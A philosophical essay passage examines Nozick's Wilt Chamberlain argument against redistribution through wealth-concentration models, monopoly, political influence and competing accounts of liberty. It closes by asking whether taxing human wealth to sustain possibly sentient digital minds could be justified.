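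All of these models describe bets, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, but Chamberlain's trades benefit both sides. A fan who pays 25 cents for a game they value at 60 is better off, even though they count as a loser in a model that tracks only money. The basic model also leaves out production and wages. In real life, someone who loses their savings still gets regular pay, which works rather like the tax. The economist Gabriel Zucman, an adviser on Senator Warren's wealth tax proposal, told The Pudding (2022) only that the model "seems relevant as a simple statistical model of wealth distributions".

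Boghosian claims much more, comparing the free market to a casino that nobody can leave. His evidence is that a version of the model with three adjustable numbers fits American wealth data from three decades to within a sixth of a per cent. The fit is impressive, but it does not show that wealth became concentrated in the way the model describes, since other processes could produce the same curve. The role of luck does refute people who think the rich must have earned their wealth by cleverness or hard work. Boghosian thinks it also refutes people who defend inequality by saying that everyone traded voluntarily, but Nozick's defence did not assume that the rich had earned their wealth, and he was happy to let people keep what they won in bets.

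The model still helps Rawls's case. It shows that extreme inequality can develop from equal shares when every step is fair and voluntary, and that inspecting the steps one at a time would never reveal the cause. But the model leaves out power, so a person who owns everything in it does not thereby control anyone.

### The town mine

Weltman describes how a rich Chamberlain could turn money into lasting control by investing in profitable businesses, reinvesting the returns and leaving the result to children who do the same. How fast he pulls ahead depends on how his investments do compared with other people's. Suppose he earns 5 per cent a year above inflation on his $260,000, and a spectator earns 3 per cent on $9,999.75. After sixty years his heirs have about $4.9 million and the spectator's have about $59,000. Both families are richer, but the ratio of their wealth has risen from 26 to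 82, when equal returns would have kept it at 26.

In a sharper example from Horowitz, everyone in a town works in its mine. Chamberlain gets so rich that he buys the mine, fires all the workers and offers to rehire them at a much lower wage. If the mine used to pay $100 a day and the miners' best alternative is worth $60 after travel costs, they will come back for $65, and each will be $35 a day worse off. Nobody has used force or lied, but most people will feel that something has gone wrong.

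But Chamberlain's fortune may not be the problem. The mine was the town's only employer before he bought it, so the previous owner could have cut wages too. His fortune would matter more if the town had two mines competing for workers and he could afford to buy both. But the numbers in Nozick's story make that purchase unlikely. Twenty-seven spectators who pooled their money would have more than Chamberlain, so a few dozen miners could outbid him if they organised in time. The example works only with a much poorer town or a much richer Chamberlain, so egalitarians need Rawls's long run of exchanges, not just one season.

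The 20 per cent tax from earlier would not protect the miners, because it leaves Chamberlain with $210,000, still enough to buy a $200,000 mine. A rule that redistributes only to break up monopolies, like the one among Horowitz's examples, would protect them better, and a state could enforce it without monitoring every ticket sale. Nozick would still object that the rule overrides a sale both parties wanted, unless the purchase also breached the Lockean proviso. Miners with an alternative worth $60 a day are probably well above his baseline for that proviso.

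Cohen (1995) argues in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that workers lack power even where no employer has a monopoly. He writes that modern capitalist law forbids slavery, so everyone has the right to work for no one, but only some people have the means to exercise that right. A long history of market transactions leaves the rest "forced to work for some or other person or group". A miner with fifty possible employers, for example, can refuse any one of them but still has to work for one of the others.

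Being able to leave any one employer matters a great deal, because it keeps wages up and discourages bosses from being tyrants. Libertarians can add that people would have to work under almost any economic system, since someone has to produce the food. Cohen's objection was narrower: he objected to people having to work *under* somebody when others with enough property do not. In D1 nobody has to do so for a while, since each person has $10,000 and could live on it for some months while looking for a better offer or starting a business. Savings of that size protect workers however rich Chamberlain is. So Cohen's argument gives egalitarians a good reason to care how little the poorest have, and a weaker reason to limit how much the richest have.

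### Wealth and influence over laws

If a fortune also buys influence over laws, guaranteeing a minimum for the poorest is not enough. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page looked for such influence in 1,779 changes to American federal policy that were proposed from 1981 to 2002 and covered by national polls. For each proposal, they estimated the share of supporters among people with median incomes and among people who earn more than 90% of the population. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

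Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, taken alone, predicted what the government did. But when they added affluent citizens and interest groups to the statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent citizens on the same scale. With the other groups held neutral, a proposal had an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. For average citizens, the chance stayed at about 30 per cent whether few or many were in favour.

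Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015) objected that average and affluent citizens usually want the same things. Their views correlate at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, which makes it very hard to tell with a statistical method whose opinion made the difference. Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had a bit more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over 20 per cent of the trials, the method still estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero.

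Bashir also went through the original data and found 185 proposals on which average and affluent Americans were on opposite sides. Average Americans got their way on 47 per cent of them, which probably reflects less than equal influence. The government adopted only about a third of all the proposals in the data, so whoever opposes a change starts with an advantage, and Bashir notes that average citizens were more often the opponents in these disputes. If they opposed the change 60 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure), they would be expected to win about 53 per cent of the disputes even if the government ignored everyone's opinion. Their lower actual rate suggests that the affluent had somewhat more influence, though with 185 cases the gap could be due to chance.

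Gilens and Page later restated their finding on Election Law Blog, but accepted that some of the critiques were sensible. The evidence supports the modest claim that richer Americans have more say than others, but not that they nearly always win. All three groups' positions together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did, and 23 per cent of proposals went through when neither income group favoured them.

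Whom the study counted as affluent also matters for the dispute with Nozick. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so the group consists of people like dentists and middle managers, not people with great fortunes. Gilens and Page argue that the truly rich probably have even more influence. They cite a survey in which the views of the top 2 per cent of earners matched those of the top 10 per cent much more closely than those of the average respondent. They may be right, but the study doesn't show how the affluent get their way. If they do it by giving money to candidates, taxing fortunes like Chamberlain's would help, but it would change very little if politicians simply went to the same universities as the affluent and share their outlook.

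### Innocent acts and compounded consequences

Mack demanded that defenders of patterns explain how innocuous transactions can make a just world unjust. Barnes suggested that the explanation might lie in the consequences of the resulting distribution. Following Nagel, he pointed out that principles of justice are meant for whole societies over long periods, so it is a mistake to judge the payments to Chamberlain in isolation. One such fortune may do nobody much harm, but many could compound into extreme inequality, which could then harm people in other ways.

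Suppose a buyer acquires a region's ten mines one at a time. After each of the first nine purchases, miners can still look for work with another mine owner in the region, but after the tenth they can't. The tenth sale is the same kind of act as the first, and the tenth seller may not know about the other nine. The miners lose their alternatives because of the ten sales combined.

Barnes considered two answers a libertarian might give. One is that consequences have no bearing on whether a freely chosen distribution is just, which he found implausible. The other, which he attributed to Mack, is that such fortunes will have good consequences overall. Barnes replied that this is an empirical claim and that Mack had offered no evidence for it.

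Rodgers and Rodgers reply that Barnes had not read widely enough. They say that the proviso already limits harmful transfers, and that Mack did offer evidence in a different article, where he cited two economic histories. They describe *The Rise of the Western World* as largely an attempt to explain why private property has the benefits Nozick claimed for it, and *How the West Grew Rich* as linking greater freedom to greater prosperity. They add that a market can satisfy the proviso without being the best possible system, as long as it leaves people enough opportunity to use their abilities.

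The point about the proviso weakens Mack's position more than Rodgers and Rodgers acknowledge. If a series of transfers can breach the proviso, then on Nozick's own theory innocuous transactions can add up to an injustice, and Mack can't treat that idea as something only defenders of patterns have to explain. He and Barnes disagree about how bad the consequences must be before they count, and a libertarian who sets the threshold at severe deprivation needs a reason from outside the Chamberlain story.

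The economic histories are relevant to the part of the dispute about prosperity. It is hard to deny that people in market societies became much richer over the last three centuries, and an egalitarian who predicts general ruin from free exchange has to explain that. But over the same period those societies built public schools, taxed inheritances and broke up monopolies, so we can't infer from their record what free exchange would have done without such corrections. Rising wages also don't show that workers have more than one employer to choose from.

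Rodgers and Rodgers say they are not trying to settle the empirical question, only to show that Barnes overlooked the evidence that Nozick and Mack had given. Barnes said that compounded fortunes could do great harm, and the yard-sale model and the ten mines likewise show only what could happen. Rawls made a stronger claim, that background justice tends to erode. Egalitarians who want to rely on this claim need evidence about actual economies, and a study of American policy polls provides only a little.

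### A smaller state, or fewer things for sale

Nozick answered the worry about politics differently. He argued that rich people want political power mainly because the state can enrich some citizens at the expense of others. If the state lost that ability, they would have little to gain from capturing it. But a state that grew strong enough to restrain the rich would be more valuable to capture, and he called expanding the state for this purpose "a poor strategy".

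Some of what Gilens and Page report fits this well. Hospitals and drug companies lobby for health care spending, and the farm lobby wants agricultural subsidies, neither of which a minimal state would offer. But defence contractors lobby for weapons, and a minimal state still has an army. It also has police and courts, and the owner of the town's only mine would gain a lot from police who cleared away strikers and judges who always read employment contracts in his favour. Gilens and Page also found that affluent individuals, unlike business groups, tend to want lower government spending on practically everything. They might use their influence to shrink the state, so a small state may be one the rich have already captured.

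Boghosian cites the former Soviet republics as a warning, saying that at least ten of the fifteen became oligarchies after their governments cut redistribution and hurriedly privatised state property. Many of the new owners got their factories and oil fields through political connections, and Nozick would have called for rectification, so this isn't a fair test of his theory. But it does suggest that shrinking the state is risky when nobody has first settled who is entitled to what.

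The miners' problem doesn't depend on politics, because Chamberlain can cut their wages under a minimal state without bribing or lobbying anyone.

Another option is to leave fortunes alone and limit what money can buy. The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended this approach in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), arguing that wealth does less harm if it can't be exchanged for things like votes, public office or favourable verdicts. Suppose the law caps political donations at $500 a person. Chamberlain keeps his whole $250,000 and can buy any car he likes, but he can give a candidate no more than a fan can. The state also doesn't have to put a figure on lost influence, as it would to set a tax by the method in the million-fan example.

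Rawls thought that citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy, whatever their wealth, so he favoured public funding of election campaigns and limits on contributions.

Nozick's complaint about forbidding "capitalist acts between consenting adults" applies better to a cap on political spending than to a tax. Someone who has paid a 20 per cent tax may spend the rest on anything, including ten thousand leaflets, whereas a cap would forbid them to print leaflets beyond the limit. The US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending for much the same reason in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), although it upheld limits on donations to candidates. Caps can also be evaded, because a rich man who can't give to a candidate can buy a newspaper, fund a research institute or promise officials well-paid jobs when they retire, and each of these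 needs another rule. A limit on fortunes would weaken all of these routes at once, but it would also take money from rich people who don't want political influence.

Caps on donations would not help the miners either, because Chamberlain bought the mine in an ordinary purchase. The miners need a rule about monopolies or about how an owner may treat staff.

Rawls came to doubt that modest corrections would be enough. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, stresses that the later Rawls thought welfare-state capitalism could not satisfy his principles of justice. In that system a small group may own most of the land and businesses, and the state tops up poorer people's incomes afterwards. Rawls preferred to spread ownership widely from the start or to put productive property under some form of democratic control. Either would be a much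 bigger change than a 20 per cent tax on basketball earnings. Egalitarians who defend only the tax and use his argument about background justice must therefore explain why a correction he thought too weak would be enough.

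## Whether the appeal to liberty also counts against private property

An income tax, a ban on monopolies and a cap on political donations all stop people from doing something they want to do. In a passage headed "How Liberty Upsets Patterns", Nozick counted such interference against any attempt to keep a society to a pattern. But Chamberlain's box of quarters is safe only because guards, police and courts will stop anyone else from taking the money. If redistribution is objectionable because it interferes with people, private property seems objectionable for the same reason. We can call this the parity argument.

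### The train to Glasgow

In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen imagined a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is physically able to board the train, but if she does so without a ticket, the conductor will put her off. If she walks out of Selfridge's with a sweater she hasn't paid for, someone will stop her and take it back. In both cases another person interferes with her, and would not do so if she had the money.

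Cohen also compared two people who can't board a plane, one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. Most of us would say that the state limits the first traveller's freedom, but the airline limits the second's in the same way.

He was attacking the common view that poverty limits what people can do but not how free they are. On this view, people are free to do whatever nobody will stop them from doing, and lacking money is like lacking strength. If the main job of government is to protect freedom, then relieving poverty is not part of that job. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin and Rawls both accepted the view about poverty but not the conclusion about government. Rawls said that poverty reduces the worth of a person's liberty but not the liberty itself.

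Cohen granted, for the sake of argument, that only interference by other people limits freedom, but he denied that lacking money is like lacking strength. A paralysed man can't cross a square even if nobody would stop him, whereas the woman who can't afford a ticket could board the train if the conductor let her. Cohen agreed that the rich aren't allowed to take sweaters without paying either, but pointed out that they can get one by paying and she can't get one at all. The state is involved even if the conductor doesn't work for it, because its backing is normally what allows conductors and shop staff to stop people.

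Cohen concluded that distributing property means distributing rights to interfere with other people. If I own a field, I may cross it undisturbed, and I may have the police remove anyone else who tries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* describes private property as including this right to exclude others, even those who need the thing more.

The same thing happens in the Chamberlain story, although Nozick doesn't mention it. The spectators pay because the arena has a gate. If a fan without a quarter climbs the fence and takes an empty seat, a steward will throw the fan out. Bader cites writers who go further, calling every market exchange coercive because the seller threatens to withhold something and the state enforces the threat. That stretches the meaning of "coercive" considerably, but the parity argument depends only on the fact that stewards and tax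 collectors both stop people from doing things.

Nozick complained that maintaining a patterned distribution requires continual interference, but so does enforcing property rights. The arena, for example, needs stewards at every game to keep out people without tickets. Most people never encounter a steward because they don't try to get in free, just as most taxpayers never encounter a bailiff. Cohen counted people as unfree to do something if others would stop them if they tried, so by his definition both property and taxation restrict freedom even when no one has to be stopped.

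Nozick accepted that when someone takes ownership of an unowned thing, everyone else loses the liberty to use it. If I appropriate a grain of sand from Coney Island, nobody else may do as they like with that grain. He thought this was unobjectionable as long as it left nobody worse off, and there is plenty of other sand. That is sensible, but it means that one person may end other people's liberty without their consent if they don't lose by it overall. A defender of taxes could ask why the state may not restrict Chamberlain's liberty on similar terms. Nozick would answer that Chamberlain has a right to his money, whereas nobody else had a right to the sand, but this answer appeals to rights rather than liberty.

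### Liberty as not being stopped

Whether the parity argument succeeds depends on what "liberty" means. On one account, people have liberty to the extent that others don't stop them from acting, even if those others have a right to stop them. Philosophers call this account non-moral because we can tell how free someone is without first settling who is in the right. Taxation and property both limit liberty in this sense, as do laws against assault. A libertarian who objects to the tax then has to show that the liberty it removes is greater or more valuable than the liberty it provides.

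It is hard to show that redistribution reduces liberty overall. Suppose Chamberlain lives in a poorer society than Nozick's, and the state collects $50,000 from him and gives it to 500 people who can't afford a $100 train fare. Chamberlain can no longer drive a $50,000 car out of the showroom without someone stopping him, but 500 people can now take the train without a conductor removing them. Many people would say there is now more liberty than before.

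A libertarian could reply that low taxes make a society richer over time, so that eventually more people can afford the train. The political philosopher John Gray, who wrote a reply to Cohen, thinks that capitalist institutions best promote freedom. He may be right, and Cohen didn't deny it in his essay on money. Cohen said that every form of society grants some freedoms and takes away others, so we can't condemn one merely because some people in it are unfree to do some things. But Gray's claim is about which institutions have the best results, so it needs economic evidence, which might favour a 20 per cent tax over no tax.

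We also need some way to add up freedoms across people. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, illustrates the difficulty using the abolition of slavery in the United States, which freed about 12 per cent of the population. Abolition surely made the country freer, but it also ended the slaveholders' freedom to command other people's labour, so on a non-moral account we would have to subtract something for their loss. Most people would refuse to subtract anything, because nobody had a right to own slaves. If they are correct, we care whether people had a right to do what they wanted to do, as well as whether they were stopped.

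*Mr. Morgan's Yacht*, an essay on Cohen's treatment of property, raises a similar doubt. It agrees with his refusal to build morality into the definition of liberty, but argues that the resulting definition may leave out too much to explain why liberty matters. It adds that possession has some moral appeal even when freedom isn't the issue. That seems right. Snatching the hat from a man's head is worse than refusing to lend him one, even if he ends up bareheaded either way. But this appeal covers only a small part of what people own, because they don't physically possess most of it. Chamberlain doesn't carry his $250,000 with him, and a rich man can own a yacht he has never boarded.

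### Liberty as doing what one has a right to do

A libertarian can avoid these problems with a rights-based account of liberty. As Bader states it, people are unfree to do something only if they have a right to do it and others violate their rights by preventing them. The woman at the station has no right to a seat, so the conductor doesn't reduce her liberty by putting her off the train. Slaveholders had no right to other people's labour, so abolition took no liberty from them.

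Nozick treated voluntary action in much the same way. On his view, I still act voluntarily when facts of nature limit my options, as when I walk somewhere because I can't fly there unaided. If other people limit my options, whether I act voluntarily "depends upon whether these others had the right to act as they did". He could therefore count the worker who must take a job or starve, and the last couple in his marriage example, as acting voluntarily.

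On this account, neither enforcing just property rights nor enforcing a just tax limits anyone's liberty. An egalitarian who thinks that Chamberlain was never entitled to the $50,000 can therefore say that collecting it doesn't restrict his liberty. We have to know who has a right to the money before we can tell whether the tax restricts Chamberlain's liberty, so his liberty can't be what gives him that right. Bader describes the Chamberlain argument as circular, running from entitlements to liberty and back to entitlements. He credits the underlying point to Cohen, Cheyney Ryan and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In "Yours, Mine, and Ours" (1977), Ryan objected that Nozick already assumes that people have property rights when he appeals to liberty to support them.

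Some libertarians openly define liberty in terms of property rights. *Property in a Humane Economy*, a book review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, states that the libertarian notion of liberty becomes incoherent without them. This position is consistent, but someone who holds it can't persuade an undecided reader to accept strong property rights by appealing to the value the reader already places on liberty.

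The Chamberlain story is persuasive partly because readers can slide from one meaning of liberty to the other. When we picture officials stopping a willing fan from paying a willing player, the state looks oppressive simply because it is stopping people. By that standard, the steward who throws out the fence-climber would look oppressive too. We overlook the steward's interference because the fence-climber had no right to be there, but that reason comes from the rights-based account.

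The rights-based account also implies that a burglar whom the state rightly imprisons has lost no liberty, which is odd, since he is confined to a cell. Its defenders can accept this because they think of liberty as something others must respect, not as a good the state should maximize. On that view, it makes sense to count only violations of rights. Bader agrees that such an account is useful for classifying wrongs, but we can't use it to determine which acts are wrong.

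Nozick also tentatively suggested something that helps the egalitarian: your right to deal with others extends only to people who have a right to deal with you. If the state rightly keeps a prisoner in solitary confinement, it doesn't violate my freedom of speech by keeping the prisoner from hearing me. This supports the distinction between the fans' right to give and Chamberlain's right to keep, since their right to pay him would extend only as far as his right to receive. Nozick thought that adults normally lose such rights only by doing wrong, and Chamberlain has done nothing wrong. But this counts against the egalitarian only if Chamberlain had a right to the full amount to begin with.

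### Exchanges that Nozick's own theory forbids

Nozick's theory has a further difficulty, because it too requires the state to block some voluntary exchanges. Suppose someone has bought five of the six wells in a desert settlement, and the owner of the sixth wants to sell to the same buyer. Both are consenting adults and neither has lied. But the sale could breach the Lockean proviso by letting the buyer charge so much that people end up worse off than if the wells had stayed open to all. Nozick held that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, so owners may not transfer a thing into a collection that breaches it. His state would therefore have to forbid the sale or limit what the buyer may charge, either of which would forbid a capitalist act between consenting adults.

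The proviso thus works like a very weak pattern. It sets a level below which no one may fall because of other people's property. Free exchange can push people below that level, and somebody has to watch for breaches.

Nozick said that the proviso concerns one particular way in which people's appropriations affect others, not the overall shape of the outcome. If only one surgeon can perform an operation, patients may depend on the surgeon completely, but the surgeon hasn't made them worse off by appropriating anything they need. This distinguishes the proviso from a principle of equality, but it doesn't answer the complaint about interference, because the sixth owner loses the sale either way.

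Nozick also denied that the proviso overrides anyone's rights. He thought the sixth owner never had a right to sell into a monopoly, so the state takes nothing away by blocking the sale. An egalitarian can likewise say that Chamberlain's title to the quarters was always subject to a tax that helps keep later exchanges fair, so the state overrides no right by collecting it. Nozick could deny that titles carry this particular limit, but he has already accepted that they can carry one.

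A better defence appeals to how often the state interferes. Nozick thought the proviso would almost never come into play, whereas a 20 per cent tax applies to every pay packet. If interference with exchange is bad in itself, a state that blocks one sale in a century does far less harm than a state that taxes them all. This is a fair point about exchange, but the first state doesn't necessarily interfere less overall, because using guards to keep people away from the wells is also interference.

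Since owners can satisfy the proviso by paying compensation, it can work much like a tax. In a footnote, Nozick discussed a bolder version of this idea from the French socialist Charles Fourier. Fourier thought that civilisation had deprived people of the liberty to gather food, pasture animals and hunt, and that society owed them a guaranteed minimum in return. Nozick said this went too far, because compensation would be due only to people who had lost more from civilisation than they had gained. He disagreed with Fourier about how many people have suffered a loss overall, not about whether people can be owed something for a lost liberty.

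### Self-ownership instead of liberty

Libertarians can respond by basing property rights on something other than liberty, usually self-ownership, the idea that people own their bodies and abilities as they might own a house. This would explain why the tax is worse than what the conductor does. The tax takes what Chamberlain earned by using his own body, while the conductor keeps the woman off something that was never hers.

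This fits Nozick's comparison of taxes on earnings with forced labour. Many people see a difference, since taxpayers can choose what work they do. Nozick replied that we can imagine forced labour that offers a choice of two jobs, then of three, and so on. Mack thinks the common belief that Nozick explicitly built his theory on self-ownership comes mainly from Cohen. In *Are freedom and equality compatible?*, Cohen (1995) warned egalitarians that they can't dismiss self-ownership just by insisting on equality, because the idea has an appeal of its own.

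If libertarians take this route, they give up the claim that liberty by itself rules out patterns. Their objection also becomes narrower, because self-ownership counts most strongly against taxes on work and much less against taxes on inheritances or land, which nobody made with their own body. They also have to explain how people who own only themselves come to own wells and arenas. Locke answered that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick himself mocked this answer by asking whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice.

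Cohen also found a dilemma in the idea of self-ownership. Libertarians count a worker as a self-owner even if he owns nothing except himself and needs an owner's permission to use anything or even stand anywhere. If self-ownership is compatible with having so little choice, it is also compatible with an egalitarian society in which the community controls the land. If it requires more choice, the worker doesn't own himself in the sense that matters. Cohen admitted that this conclusion is awkward for both sides, since egalitarians and Nozick then both have trouble accommodating real freedom. Left-libertarians accept self-ownership but still support redistribution. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, bases redistribution on everyone's rights to natural resources.

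### Steady rules and a fixed total

Another reply is that property does interfere with people, but more predictably than a pattern would. The woman at the station knows before she leaves home that she will need a ticket. Trespass law stays much the same from year to year, while a state that aims at a pattern has to keep adjusting its rules as people trade. One of the main classical liberal challenges listed in the dissertation *Egalitarian Liberalism And Economic Freedom* is the claim that only full ownership rights can best support a stable system of property.

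People can foresee a known tax about as well as they can foresee the law of trespass, so predictability is a weak reason to oppose the tax. Property rules also have unpredictable effects. Even if the law of trespass stays the same for a century, a new owner can put up a fence next week and close a path that villagers have used all their lives.

The reply also concedes the main point of the parity argument. If predictability makes interference acceptable, then interference isn't wrong in itself, and we have to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of different rules. And predictability can't be all that matters, because a law that barred women from owning land would be unacceptable even though it was perfectly predictable.

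Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* (1996), a critical review, explains that in *An Essay on Rights* Steiner considers people unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible. He means very specific actions, such as fetching this can of beer from this refrigerator at this moment. We can fetch beer from our refrigerators, which the ancient Athenians couldn't do, but our neighbours will stop us from fetching it from theirs. On the reviewer's reading, every can I put in my own refrigerator adds one freedom for me and one unfreedom for my neighbour. Steiner concluded that the total amount of liberty never changes, only its distribution, and he called this the Law of Conservation of Liberty.

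If Steiner is right, the tax on Chamberlain moves some liberty from him to the 500 people who can now take the train, and the total stays the same. Libertarians who accept this must stop claiming that a minimal state contains more liberty than other states, but they no longer have to worry that someone will justify violating their rights as a way to increase the total. Egalitarians can't defend the 500 train journeys as a net gain in liberty, so they have to argue that the tax distributes liberty better. They may not mind, because the same reasoning implies that the abolition of slavery didn't increase liberty either, and it would be strange to think less of abolition for that reason.

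The reviewer was not convinced that the total amount of freedom is fixed, and gave a good counterexample. Steiner had written that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but couldn't both have been free to win. The reviewer replied that if they had met in a match, each would have been free to concede, since nobody was stopping either of them, even though they couldn't both have conceded. Two people can therefore both have a freedom that only one of them can exercise. For example, two passengers can both be free to take the last seat on a bus until one of them sits down. If the driver reserves the seat for the first passenger, the second loses that freedom and the first gains no new one. Private property could reduce the total in this way, or increase it by giving somebody a reason to run a second bus, so we again have to compare the effects of different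 systems.

### What the tax still needs

Mack would say that much of this misses Nozick's real complaint, which is that patterned theories assign people shares and then take them back. But he admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick's remark about continuous interference makes the complaint look like an appeal to liberty. The parity argument doesn't apply to this complaint, which depends on what rights came with the shares in D1. However, anyone who relies on the complaint is no longer arguing that redistribution is wrong because it interferes with people.

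Libertarians therefore can't treat liberty as a decisive objection to the tax. On a non-moral account, property limits liberty too, and on a rights-based account we don't know whether the tax limits it until we know whose money it is. But this doesn't show that the tax is just. The lock on my door limits a burglar's liberty in the non-moral sense, but he still has no claim to come in. Likewise, the conductor's interference with the woman doesn't entitle her to a free seat.

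The conductor does need a reason to stop her, and there is a fairly good one, since somebody has to pay for the trains. The tax also needs a reason, which could be that some people lack necessities, that children start life on very unequal terms, or that a few owners have too much power over everyone else. Without such a reason, the parity argument doesn't justify the tax. If the state took $50,000 from Chamberlain to build a tax official a swimming pool, it might interfere with people no more than property law already does, but it would still wrong him.

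## What the replies show about taking human wealth for digital minds

Taxing Chamberlain requires a reason, and those considered so far all concern human beings, such as miners with one employer or children who start life poor. Digital minds might provide another reason. Suppose the state collects $50,000 from Chamberlain as before, but spends it on keeping digital minds running instead of dividing it among the spectators. Cohen, Rawls and Nagel had human recipients in mind when they answered Nozick, so their arguments may not all support this transfer.

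### Why digital minds might have strong claims

Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more well-being from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being and so seems to require giving the monsters everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers could make such beings real. They prefer the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

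Part of their argument is that digital minds could outnumber humans, which would increase the combined strength of the minds' claims. A human takes about twenty years to raise, but a computer could copy an adult digital mind as easily as any other program, given the hardware to run it.

Digital minds might also be cheap to sustain. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year. If sustaining the human costs $1,000 a month, each digital mind costs $100 a year, so $12,000 buys either one year of human life or 120 years of digital life.

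They also expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, because computer chips work millions of times faster than neurons fire. Doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so a year of experience costs about the same at any speed, but a faster mind can benefit from far more money. With $100,000, a mind that costs $100 a year to run at human speed could live through about a thousand years of its own time in one calendar year, while a human who is already comfortable would get something like a nicer car.

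A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that copying doesn't make any individual a super-beneficiary. A billion minds that each cost as much to keep as a human would have a large combined claim, but none would get more from a dollar than we do. This matters to egalitarians who compare individuals' claims one by one instead of adding them up. The post also argues that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheap to run, beyond the falling price of computing.

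Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude that humans must hand everything over. They note that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, often treat giving away our own possessions as admirable but optional and forbid redistributing the possessions of others. This protects human owners only to the extent that they are entitled to what they hold, and the dispute over premise 2 is about that extent. Rawls called his theory deontological and still supported redistribution. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds could have strong claims to state aid and natural resources even if nobody violates a deontological rule.

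### Present AI systems

Nobody knows whether any existing AI system has welfare. McClelland's *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes that a being matters morally only if it is sentient, meaning it has experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, an AI without such experiences has no welfare to consider, but we are deeply uncertain whether AI can have them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built.

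The law is clearer, at least in the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with rights of their own, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way. The Utah Legislature's statute (2024) rules out both the kind of legal personhood a company has and the kind a human has. Delaware is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would manage, but Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still a draft. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who support the plan, explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that the company could hold property at the agent's direction and would have a person or another entity as its single member, so the agent itself would own nothing.

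### What a freely paid owner can say

A retired teacher might have a $300,000 house and $100,000 in savings, all from a salary that a private school willingly paid. If the state proposed a tax to keep digital minds running, the teacher could object that every dollar came from a free agreement, so nobody else has a claim to any of it.

This objection fails if people's just starting shares never included absolute title. The school could pass on only the title it had, which may always have been subject to tax. The school's voluntary payment shows that the money is now the teacher's, but not that the teacher owes nothing to anyone else.

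The teacher has a better objection, though. Chamberlain knew his tax rate before the season, but the teacher saved for forty years under rules that didn't mention digital minds. A sudden charge on those savings is more like raising the ticket price after the game. An egalitarian who relies on advance notice can therefore defend a tax on future earnings much more easily than a charge on existing savings.

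Cohen's point about consent also applies to AI services. If millions of people each pay $20 a month for one, they have agreed to the payment, but not to the fortune its owner builds or the influence that fortune brings.

Consent from the digital minds that provide such a service is harder to interpret. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They add that consent may not be enough to protect an AI engineered to agree. Suppose a company builds a mind that is delighted to work for nothing and would still agree if it knew every consequence. The arrangement passes Cohen's full-knowledge test. But the company chose the preferences that made the mind agree, so its agreement is weak evidence that the terms are fair. Anyone who adopts Cohen's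 principle would have to add a condition about where each party's preferences came from.

### Minds that arrive after others own everything

Cohen counted people not yet born among the third parties whom the payments to Chamberlain might harm. Digital minds created in 2050 would be in a similar position. Somebody would already own every chip, power station and building, so the point that third parties still have their own shares would not apply to these minds. They would also lack some advantages that human children have, such as parents who might leave them a house.

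Nozick's Lockean proviso would rarely help digital minds. Without privately owned factories and data centres, there might be no digital minds, so a digital mind would find it hard to argue that private ownership has made it worse off. An egalitarian would do better to ask what digital minds are owed once they exist, as with distant human generations.

Digital minds differ from the unborn in an important way, because somebody will have decided to make each digital mind, while distant generations will exist partly by accident. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI's developers, and anyone who causes a particular copy to exist, must consider its welfare if it has moral status. It seems natural to charge them first. If a company creates 1,000 minds that each cost $100 a year to run, the annual $100,000 is a cost of doing business, and the teacher can fairly ask why a stranger should pay it.

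This doesn't fully protect the teacher. We expect parents to feed their children, but if the parents die or go bankrupt, most people think the community should feed them, and childless taxpayers contribute. Similarly, if the company fails and its minds face deletion, we have to ask again what everyone else, including the teacher, owes them.

### Great fortunes and ordinary savings

The argument from accumulated power depends on wealth becoming concentrated, and AI may concentrate it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains that workers have historically gained when the rich accumulated more machines. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra machines earned less and less for their owners while wages rose. If robots and computers can do all the work, this no longer happens, and almost all income goes to whoever owns the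 machines.

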